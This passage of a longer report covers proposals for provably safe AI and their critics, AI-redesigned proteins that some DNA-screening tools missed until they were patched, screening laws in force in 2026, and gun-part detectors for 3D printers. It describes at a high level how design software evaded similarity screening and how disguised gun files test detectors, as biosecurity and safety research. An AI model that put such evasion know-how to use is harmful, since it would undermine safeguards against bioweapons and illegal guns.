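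Probabilities make the framework more like the regulation of medicines. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, just as selling a drug without one is. But drug companies get their bounds from trials, and a drug can't change its behavior to pass a trial. The comparison is a good argument for requiring a numerical bound but a weaker one for requiring proof.

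### When the specification is a list

Dalrymple and colleagues describe two very different kinds of safe DNA synthesis. In the ambitious version, an AI "bioengineering agent" would verify that the risk of a sequence being used harmfully stays below a cautious limit. Its world model would have to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. Elsewhere, they list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier tasks, which need no complex specification.

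The second version is easier because someone has already chosen the pathogens, so the specification can be a list of their sequences and a rule for how close a match has to be. A proof would show that the device compared the whole order with the whole list and found no match, but not that the list was complete or that a sequence unlike anything on it was harmless. The device is still a detector, although it can prove that it ran the check as specified.

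Proving the comparison correct would help somewhat. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous sequences, a list contains 900 of them, and faulty screening software misses 9 of those 900. The software would let 109 dangerous sequences through. A proved comparison would catch the 9 but still miss the 100 that are not on the list. It would also still block harmless genes that happened to match something on the list. The benefit would be greatest on a benchtop machine, where no supplier can confirm that the screening software ran properly.

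A list of known sequences is an easily measured stand-in for harm. In the framework's discussion of specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a stand-in may track harm well under normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI optimizes against the measurement.

Bringing back the list may also bring back secrecy. HHS's security concerns suggest that the list should be secret, but then the sender can't write the proof. The list's keeper has to make the comparison and vouch for the result, so the certificate becomes a signature rather than a proof. The keeper could add a zero-knowledge proof that the comparison was honest, but outsiders still couldn't judge whether the list was any good. This would undermine one of the framework's main attractions for Dalrymple and colleagues, who want regulators and the public to be able to examine and debate safety specifications.

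The specification for a 3D printer that "provably makes no gun parts" would likewise need a library of parts or a description of forbidden shapes.

### Approving designs instead of listing dangers

A specification can also list what the machine may make. The machine would produce a design only if it belonged to an approved set or had a valid signature from whoever maintained the set. It would refuse unknown hazards by default, and nobody would have to decide how closely a design may resemble a prohibited one.

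Omohundro suggested something similar for DNA in a 2024 online discussion. A governing body would sign sequences it considered safe, and synthesizers would make only those. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research.

The requirement would mainly hinder work on new designs. A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 variants that differ by one base and about 4.5 million that differ by two. Approving the original gene covers none of these, and approving the whole family would require knowing that every member was harmless, which biologists often can't predict. The rule would barely affect a hospital that makes the same few diagnostic tests every day, but it would remove much of a research laboratory's reason for owning a synthesizer. A team working on a vaccine in a new outbreak would have to wait for approval when delays matter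 most.

An approved catalog could similarly suit a repair shop that prints standard spare parts, but not a workshop that needs a bracket for an unusual pipe. In the earlier illustration, 100 of every million print jobs were gun parts. If every job used a new design, reviewers would have to examine 999,900 harmless designs to keep out those 100.

Proof also has a smaller role under this rule, since it can establish only that the synthesizer requires a signature.

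### Dickson's objections to proofs about harm

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, which Andrew Dickson posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2024, was the most detailed criticism of both papers. Omohundro replied at length in the comments. Some of Dickson's objections apply even to a rule about a print head, while others apply only to proofs that a product will do no harm.

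The objection about complexity belongs to the second group. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal for DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

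Omohundro agreed that nobody can yet determine automatically whether a DNA sequence is harmful, but said the proposal was much simpler. Laboratories already have committees that approve risky work, and synthesizers could require a signature from one. Tamper-sensing hardware would make the requirement hard to avoid. The plan is sensible, but Omohundro concedes Dickson's main point about DNA, because the evidence of safety is now a committee's judgment.

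Another commenter objected that nobody was making the claim Dickson attacked, since Dalrymple and colleagues had written only of "certain pathogens". That is true of one passage, but their paper also proposes the bioengineering agent, and in 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI design software would produce only what was provably safe for humans. Dickson was right to treat both as broad claims about harm.

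Missing data would be a problem even with a perfect theory of biology. Dickson points to a Google project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing for uncertainty. Omohundro did not answer this objection directly. His closest reply was that engineers already combine physical theory with experiments to get figures such as the load a ball bearing can take.

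Omohundro's answer is enough for a 200 mm limit, which requires only the length of the axis, the tool's starting position and the size of the possible errors. A technician can measure all three. Nobody has comparable measurements of a new protein's effects on every kind of human cell.

Dickson also doubted that AI would solve these problems in time. It would help with finding proofs, Dickson expected, but there was little evidence that it would soon produce complete models of biology or collect the data for them. Omohundro called this "our biggest challenge" and described a race between AI for safety and AI for unsafe capabilities. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as shown by the 65,000 lines of Lean behind the Linux checker Keel. Easier proofs help most with device limits, for which engineers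 already have the specification, but they don't supply a definition of dangerous DNA.

A commenter who favors proof-carrying code pointed out that software can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. To prove that it will never damage some other system, programmers would first have to describe every way that system could be damaged. The commenter considered this task far harder in biology.

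### Objections that reach a 200 mm limit too

Dickson's most basic objection, that mathematical proofs are about symbols while machines are physical objects, applies even to a modest device limit. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

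Omohundro replied that engineers build reliable bridges even though their models are approximate. They know when each model works, and they follow design rules based on it. A proof checker could confirm that a new design obeys those rules, so that nobody would have to trust the designer. Another participant objected that bridge rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could follow them all and still build one that falls. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and argued for better models and proofs that cover every available kind of attack.

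Rowhammer, a memory fault that Omohundro uses as an example, shows how hard that will be. In the usual digital model of a memory chip, using one cell has no effect on the others, but in some real chips, heavy use of certain cells can change the contents of their neighbors. Attackers have exploited this to steal secret keys, and a proof based on the digital model would not account for it. Omohundro wants to extend the proofs down to the electrical behavior of the chip, but also accepts that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures," so the aim is then to limit their probability and the damage they do.

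This objection weakens a proof about a print head but does not make it useless. The model behind the proof has few parts, an engineer can test each one, and a switch at the end of the axis can stop the motor if the model is wrong. For a DNA sequence, there may be no second check before someone gets hurt.

Dickson also objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a full inspection could require taking it apart. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines would have to come with intensive and continuous inspections, which would create security risks.

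Omohundro did not answer this point directly either, but elsewhere in the discussion he proposed trustworthy records of how each component was made, moved and maintained. The 2023 paper suggests protected factories and hardware that is easier to inspect. It also cites a back door that researchers built into a chip by adding a single hidden component. Running a rarely used instruction slowly charged the component until it gave an attacker access. Such a back door could exist even if the rule that the chip was supposed to enforce were correct, and a synthesizer's buyer would have little chance of finding it. This problem affects device limits and broad safety claims equally, because both rely on the chip that checks the proof.

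## AI-redesigned proteins and the repair of DNA screening, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues warned that an easily measured stand-in for harm may fail once an AI optimizes against it. DNA suppliers already relied on such a stand-in, because their software flags orders that resemble known pathogens and toxins. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported that AI design software could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. By then the team had helped close most of the gap. The repair has held up in later tests, but better design software could undo it, and few laws yet require suppliers to screen orders.

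### The study and its results

A gene is an instruction for building a protein, a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Some proteins are toxins, and others help viruses infect people. Protein-design software proposes new chains that should fold into a shape the user wants. Scientists use it to develop medicines, including antidotes to snake venom.

In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says that he and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft bioscientist, wanted to know whether existing software could redesign a toxic protein so that screening tools would miss it but it would keep its shape and potentially its function. They named their work the Paraphrase Project because a paraphrase changes the words of a sentence but keeps its meaning.

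According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and submitted the corresponding genes to four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the tools of the time could not reliably detect such redesigns. Some tools did better than others, according to their earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

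The tools' developers then wrote patches. The patched tools flagged an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that were more likely to work like the originals, and missed about 3%.

The team worked entirely on computers. They predicted which designs were likely to work but made no toxins to test those predictions. The 97% figure depends on the predictions because it excludes designs that looked less likely to work. Excluding them is sensible, since a toxin that doesn't work harms nobody, but if the predictions were wrong, some of the excluded designs could be dangerous.

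The study measured how the tools would handle an attempt that suppliers have hardly ever seen, and its figure does not mean that 3% of attacks would succeed. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

### How well the predictions held up

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a group that included NIST staff, tested AI-redesigned proteins in the laboratory for *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and found that a redesigned protein could lose its activity even when its predicted structure was nearly the same as the original's.

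They concluded that design software could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it kept working and escaped screening. Finding out which designs worked also took a lot of time, skill and money. The original study had therefore found a real flaw in the detectors, but it would have been harder to exploit than the predicted structures suggested.

This reassurance is limited because harmless stand-ins may not behave exactly like toxins, and several of the researchers had also worked on the original study. A revised summary of the laboratory study also restricts its conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024, and this field changes quickly.

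Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) sound more worried in *Beyond sequence similarity*, pointing out that AI tools can already generate working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. The two findings are compatible, because software may succeed with some proteins without being able to rewrite whichever protein its user chooses. But the reassurance depends entirely on that limitation, which developers of design software are trying to overcome for good medical reasons.

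### Why similarity is weak evidence

Sequence similarity is a useful clue to what a natural protein does because related proteins descend from a common ancestor. Evolution usually changes a protein a little at a time, and changes that break an important protein tend to die out with the organism. A natural toxin therefore usually has recognizable relatives, and a protein with a sequence much like a known toxin's often does much the same thing.

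Design software can produce a protein with a very different sequence but the same function because it isn't limited to small inherited changes. Screening that compares only sequences can miss such a protein, just as a filter meant to block the number 180 can fail if it compares only characters. If the filter's list contains "12 × 15", it will still pass "200 − 20", which gives the same result. Adding "200 − 20" to the list would not block the next expression that equals 180.

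Banknote detectors are much less exposed to this problem, because a forged note has to look much like a real one. A protein doesn't need a familiar sequence to affect the body, because its effect depends on its shape and chemistry.

Similarity screening already stopped some harmless genes, and it also misses some genes that encode redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Baum and colleagues had expected protein design to make SecureDNA gradually less effective, but hoped that screening would keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years.

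### Ten months of quiet repair

Horvitz and Wittmann noticed the gap in 2023 while preparing for a summit on biosecurity and protein design, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). They followed a practice from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. They contacted the suppliers' industry group (IGSC) and biosecurity experts in the federal government.

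Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and patch their screening methods. In repeated rounds, some participants tried to defeat the tools and others improved them. The work took about ten months, and DNA companies around the world received the patch before the paper came out in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

The episode is the best available counterexample to the claim that detectors can't keep up with AI. Developers of screening tools only had to correct their software, whereas central banks can't change the marks on banknotes already printed. The developers also had a small industry to reach, and competitors were willing to cooperate. The patch has no effect at a company that ignores updates or doesn't screen at all.

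Private disclosure also depends on the flaw being found first by people who will report it rather than exploit it. During the repair, suppliers were still screening orders with tools that some insiders knew were weak. The delay in publishing was reasonable because publishing immediately would have revealed that weakness to everyone. Horvitz expects further vulnerabilities, so the developers will have to go through private disclosure and repair again.

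In July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, much the same team as before, published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They gave the four patched tools only pieces of genes, which contain less information than whole genes. The pieces came from 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless proteins for comparison.

Two of the tools performed reliably without further changes and exceeded what the 2024 US framework asked for. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The authors concluded that patched tools are effective against the design software now in wide use.

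The result looks a little better than it is because the team tested only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole sequences. The test therefore measured whether the tools stayed reliable when given less of each sequence, and it excluded the designs that had best evaded them.

The team warned that the patched screening tools will become ineffective if someone develops software that can design working proteins with very little similarity to natural ones. According to the 2026 paper, current models were largely incapable of designing such proteins.

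### Who may see the data

The detailed results could help an attacker as well as a defender, since they show which designs each tool missed. Wittmann and colleagues therefore did not publicly release the files from their 2026 test, which include pieces of the earlier designs and each tool's decision about every piece. Researchers who want access can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organization in Geneva. The published paper also identifies the tools only by number.

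This arrangement is better than the central banks' secrecy because the team has published an outline of its methods and its overall results, and qualified outsiders can apply for the rest. But the public can't fully check the findings, and a small DNA company choosing a screening tool can't tell from the paper which one is best.

Some biosecurity specialists want to preserve this kind of uncertainty. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's four goals for 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a malicious buyer should not be able to find out easily which suppliers might let an order through. Sentinel Bio also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

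Those goals conflict to some extent. Publishing test results would embarrass weak suppliers into improving, but it would also show attackers which suppliers to approach. A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by testing suppliers in private and publishing only a list of those that pass, provided that suppliers that fail can't go on selling. Otherwise, attackers could look for weak suppliers among those missing from the list.

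### Predicting what a sequence does

The longer-term remedy is function-based screening, in which software tries to predict what a protein does, whether or not it resembles a known hazard. Abel and colleagues argue that this is feasible because working proteins are rare and follow common physical rules. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>97</sup>, possible proteins of 75 amino acids. Fewer than one in 10<sup>11</sup> sequences may perform even a simple task such as binding to another molecule.

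That fraction could still leave as many as 4 × 10<sup>86</sup> sequences, too many to list. But a protein has to fold stably and put the right chemical groups in the right places, and an AI model can learn the resulting patterns from examples.

A supplier does not need to know everything that a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose starting with small models that each look for one harmful function, such as a particular way of poisoning cells. Such a model would have three possible results:

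1. The sequence almost certainly lacks the function, so the model raises no objection.
2. The sequence probably has the function, so an expert reviews the order.
3. The model can't tell, so an expert reviews the order.

The third result matters most for redesigned proteins. An ordinary similarity search lets an unfamiliar sequence through, whereas this kind of model could stop it when the prediction is uncertain. It is unclear whether the model would correctly identify uncertain predictions. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about where such predictions fail, especially for proteins unlike any in the training data.

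They would begin with toxins, which scientists understand relatively well, then move to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Functions that depend on complicated interactions with the body would come later. The early models could be trained on toxins already described in detail in the open literature, so the work would reveal little new information.

Using many small models would also increase false alarms. Suppose a supplier runs 50 models and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders. If their errors were independent, only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of harmless orders would pass all of them, and experts would have to review the other 39%. The developers will need either much more accurate models or a way to combine their results.

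Function-based screening also brings back the problem of secrecy, because a model that has learned which changes preserve a toxin's effect contains the knowledge that an attacker lacks. Abel and colleagues want secure institutions to hold the training data and trusted companies to receive the finished models. Other suppliers would send sequences to a screening service and get back a result.

This would be a large improvement, but it would still recognize harmful sequences rather than prove that a sequence is safe. The model compares a sequence with a class of harmful functions that it has learned from examples, and its estimate can be wrong. Passing all the models would mean only that a sequence probably has none of the functions on the developers' list.

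Some commercial tools already include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues found in 2026 that no full system was fit for everyday use. They were unsure whether software could ever predict the function of a very short piece of DNA on its own. For those pieces, suppliers may have to consider the customer and the rest of the order.

Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, watermarking AI-generated proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that does this without degrading the proteins' function. A supplier that found the watermark would learn something about where a design came from. But natural proteins and designs from software without the feature don't carry it, so a missing watermark would be no reason to refuse an order.

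### What the law requires in December 2026

The White House issued a replacement for the 2024 screening framework on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers.

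Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more bases to a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers will no longer mainly attest to their own compliance. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

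The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. False statements about compliance could also bring penalties under the law against defrauding the government.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
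| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to US customers | Pending |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; it advises suppliers and users | Voluntary |

The rule for benchtop machines comes closest to requiring certified commands. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. The machine can strictly enforce the need for this trusted party's approval, but the screener will normally use a detector to decide whether to give it. The machine's safety therefore depends on the quality of the list and algorithm that NIST will maintain to determine which sequences are of concern.

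王 (2026) reports several scientists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA in the Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but criticized its vague wording and its exemption for the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new synthesizers. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it.

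The larger omission is everyone who does not take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US human pathogen research receives no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers once they have to screen some, but a company that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

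Only Congress can close this gap securely, because a later president could also withdraw the policy. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* in the Washington Examiner, the bill would also set up audits and tests in which examiners try to get past the screening. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

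Large US DNA suppliers support a law that covers the whole market. Suppliers that already screen compete with companies that save money by not screening, so they have a commercial reason to want a mandate, unlike the software companies that central banks had to win over. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

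The European proposal goes further than the US policy because it applies regardless of who funds the buyer. Mehta and Hopkins report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national screening policy, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they follow its rules.

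Mehta and Hopkins expect US rules to have influence abroad. American buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to meet US standards to sell to them. If Congress covered private buyers too, the rules could plausibly reach about half of all orders worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that AI could soon make list-based policies obsolete, and they want standards that test what a screening tool can detect. NTI similarly wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

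## Gun-part detection in 3D printers and the laws of 2026

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that would require gun-part detectors in new 3D printers, although no one had yet agreed on how accurate a detector must be. DNA suppliers, by contrast, had screened orders for about two decades before the US government decided to verify how well their screening works. The best published test suggests that software can recognize known gun parts very well. But a printer that follows either law would still print any gun part its detector did not recognize, and even a low false-positive rate could block many more harmless jobs than gun parts.

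### Three ways to look for a gun part

A detector can match files against known gun files, compare the shapes of objects, or classify G-code. Matching files is the simplest approach. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file and looks for it in a list of fingerprints of forbidden files. This is fast and almost never stops a harmless file, but it finds only exact copies.

The company Create It REAL announced an early shape detector in 2013. *Preventing 3D Gun Printing?* (2013), from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, quotes the company as saying that the software compared each model's characteristics with those of a firearm and would not display or print the model if certain features matched. For safety reasons, the user's computer stored a list of characteristics but no gun models. Fabbaloo did not know how effective the system was. Create It REAL no longer offers it, according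 to All3DP's *Creality Under Pressure in NYC DA Fight Against Ghost Guns*.

Researchers then tried more systematic measures of shape. A 2018 paper, *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, uses one called the D2 distribution. A program picks many random pairs of points on an object's surface, measures the distance between each pair, and records how often each distance occurs. A thin rod 100 mm long and a ball 50 mm across have the same average distance, about 33 mm. But about a quarter of the pairs on the rod are more than 50 mm apart, which is impossible on the ball, so their distributions differ. A neural network can learn from examples which distributions belong to weapons.

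Working from G-code is harder because the program first has to rebuild the shape. In *C3PO* (2018), Li, Ma and colleagues plotted positions from the G-code to draw silhouettes of the finished object from three directions. A neural network then sorted the images into ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. It put 93.6% of 10,360 test images in the right class. In a companion paper, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018), a similar network classified 98.16% of 9,500 test images correctly.

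These results are weak evidence of how a detector would handle unfamiliar guns. All the *C3PO* images came from 22 models, and the researchers divided the images between training and testing at random, so the network was tested on new views of objects it had been trained on. Some of its errors, however, would not matter in practice, because a printer that misclassified a revolver as a pistol would still refuse the job.

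Li and colleagues also simulated a printer that has no access to the G-code and uses cameras to monitor the object as it prints. The network reached 78.4% accuracy and, on average, made its decision about 70% of the way through the print.

### Products and a test at Columbia

Several companies now offer or are developing detectors. Print&Go's 3D GUN'T checks design files for parts that match or resemble known firearm designs, according to *Daring AM Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* describes a project to identify gun parts by their "unique design signatures". Its writer suggested catching 90% of gun parts would probably be pretty good but added that false positives matter too. No measured error rates have been found for either system, or for the geometric search that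 Physna calls mature.

The most informative published test is Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. The researchers started with 28 designs for one kind of part, a small device that makes a semi-automatic Glock pistol fire automatically. They created thousands of disguised versions and added ordinary models, including scans of everyday objects and mechanical parts. They then tested four detectors on roughly 4,000 versions of the device and 1,000 harmless models, none of which the detectors had seen.

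| Method | Score | Time per file (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 |
| Neural network that looks at pictures of the object | 0.9989 | 119 |
| Neural network that looks at points on its surface | 0.9938 | 46 |
| Fingerprint of the file | 0.50 | 1 |

The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless object. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The geometric signature, a calculated set of frequencies at which the object's surface would vibrate, did best. It missed two of the roughly 4,000 devices and raised no false alarms.

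This is strong evidence that software can recognize known designs even when someone has tried to disguise them. It also counters critics' claim that detection from shape is impossible in general. But the test covered only one small, distinctive part. Columbia University expects the methods to work equally well on other regulated parts, but this has yet to be shown, especially for parts that look more like ordinary hardware.

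The sample of harmless models was also small. A detector that wrongly stopped 0.3% of harmless objects would have about a 5% chance of checking 1,000 of them without a false alarm. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% that the researchers want for everyday use. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless models and no false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing their target rates would take 10 to 100 times as much data.

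The detectors also had the complete 3D model, and the researchers consider that the easiest stage at which to check for gun parts. There is no known comparable recent test of G-code, although New York's law covers both G-code and design files.

### New York's law

New York enacted its requirement in May 2026 as part of the state budget. The law defines a "three-dimensional printer" as any machine that can build an object from a digital design file or modify an object by cutting material away. That includes computer-controlled milling machines, and probably routers and lathes. A milling program describes only what to remove, so a detector would also need the shape of the starting block. None of the tests above covered milling.

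The list of illegal parts is broad too. It includes unfinished frames and receivers (the part of a gun that holds its working mechanism), any other major component of a firearm, and parts that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

The New York State Senate text sets out these steps before the requirement can take effect:

1. Within 90 days of the law's effective date, the state's criminal justice agency, its department of state and the State University of New York convene a working group. Members must include experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms regulation and consumer safety.
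2. Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards for detectors and for safeguards against circumvention.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the criminal justice agency issues rules.
4. One year after that, sellers may no longer sell or deliver a machine without blocking technology in New York.

If each step takes all the time allowed, the process lasts three years. The Associated Press article *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) likewise gives 2029 as the earliest date.

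If the working group determines that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. The law does not define "feasible". A detector that catches most known gun parts is clearly feasible, but one that does so without stopping many harmless jobs may not be, so the group's decision will depend largely on how many errors it will accept.

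The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the sales ban. A firearms business that breaks it faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each machine, and the attorney general can seek a court order against any seller. Someone with a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license may buy a machine without a detector, but only after the attorney general has verified the licenses and authorized the sale in writing. The exemption resembles the customer check in DNA screening because the state relies on what it knows about the buyer. A maker of film props or machine parts has no similar way to qualify.

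### A library that few people may open

Detectors need examples, so New York's criminal justice agency may build a library of gun files and add scans of guns that police have seized. It may share the library with printer manufacturers, software vendors with relevant expertise, and experts in computational design or public safety. Nobody with access may publish the contents or pass them on.

Keeping the files secret is more justified here than with banknote detectors, because someone could use them to print guns. Many of the designs already circulate online, but an official collection would be better organized and more complete. Even with the files restricted, a tester could publish the detectors' error rates.

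The state will need to decide who may do that testing. The wording could include university researchers, but it does not guarantee that independent critics will have access. Columbia's dataset is also private, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its results. If a printer refuses to print a harmless bracket, its owner may be unable to find out which design the bracket resembled.

California allows lawsuits against people who distribute digital gun files, but its new law protects those who share files solely to develop or test blocking technology or to maintain a library for that purpose.

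### How California's bill changed

California's Assembly Bill 2047 became much weaker as it went through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarizes the drafts, which at first called for the state to certify detection algorithms itself. By June 2026, the bill instead called for manufacturers to attest that their printers had working detectors, and for the state to publish a list of compliant models.

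The June draft still set detailed requirements for detectors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the state's Department of Justice would have had to set acceptable rates for false positives and false negatives, but it could not have required detectors to catch every gun part (a false-negative rate of zero). Detectors would also have had to recognize modified versions of files commonly shared online and receive regular updates.

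The draft described three ways to connect the detector to the printer:

- In the firmware design, the printer's built-in software would check all G-code before printing.
- In the single-software design, the printer would accept G-code from only one program, which would check each design file before converting it.
- Other designs could qualify if they worked at least as well. The draft's example was "handshake authentication", in which the printer would presumably confirm that an approved program had checked the file.

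Legislative staff doubted that the state could meet the draft's deadlines. California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports that they found no existing performance standards for gun-part detectors. They also questioned whether the Department of Justice had the technical expertise to write its own. ASTM International, a private standards organization, was expected to publish one only a few months before the state's September 2028 deadline.

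In August legislators rewrote the bill to wait for ASTM. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) lists what they removed, including the requirements for algorithms, the list of approved printers and a civil penalty of up to $25,000. They also dropped an exemption for printers made only for certain industries, so the weaker bill covered more machines. The final version also omits the crime of disabling a detector to make guns.

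### California's law and the wait for ASTM

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047 on September 26, 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The final text requires the Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting no later than July 1, 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology in 3D printers (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026).

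If the department finds a standard that shows the technology is feasible, it has 24 months to publish its own guidance or regulations. It may adopt ASTM's requirements, add others or draw on another state's rules. The sales ban begins one year later. If ASTM publishes in mid-2028, as legislative staff expected, the ban would begin by about mid-2031.

If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to check. Fabbaloo takes this to mean that the law will never take effect. That is likely, although the provision does not repeal the law.

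ASTM therefore has something close to a veto. Fabbaloo speculates that senators knew the technology would not work and wanted to vote for gun safety while leaving ASTM to block the requirement. A more charitable explanation is that legislators were heeding their staff, who had called the timeline very aggressive and suggested extending it. Either way, California's elected officials have left the hardest decision, how many errors to accept, to a private body and then a state agency.

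| | New York's law | California's draft of June 2026 | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers, with exemptions for some industries | 3D printers, including industrial ones |
| Who sets the standard | A state agency, advised by a working group | The Department of Justice | The Department of Justice, once ASTM has published a standard |
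| Error rates | No figures or required limits | Required limits on both kinds of error, but no demand for a zero miss rate | No figures or required limits |
| Start of the sales ban | 2029 or later | December 2029 | One year after the state publishes its rules |
| What could stop it | A finding that the technology is not feasible | No such provision | No ASTM standard by July 2029, or one that does not show feasibility |

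The enacted law is not limited to consumer printers, although Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way*, a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, says it focuses on them. The law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department may add exceptions. People can keep using the printers they own, but the law omits the June draft's exemption for private sales of older machines.

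Washington State also considered a bill to require blocking technology but did not enact it before New York acted. In June 2026 Lieb called New York's law the first of its kind and named only California as considering the same requirement. Washington's regular session had ended in March, so supporters would need a new bill in 2027.

### Cleared because nothing matched

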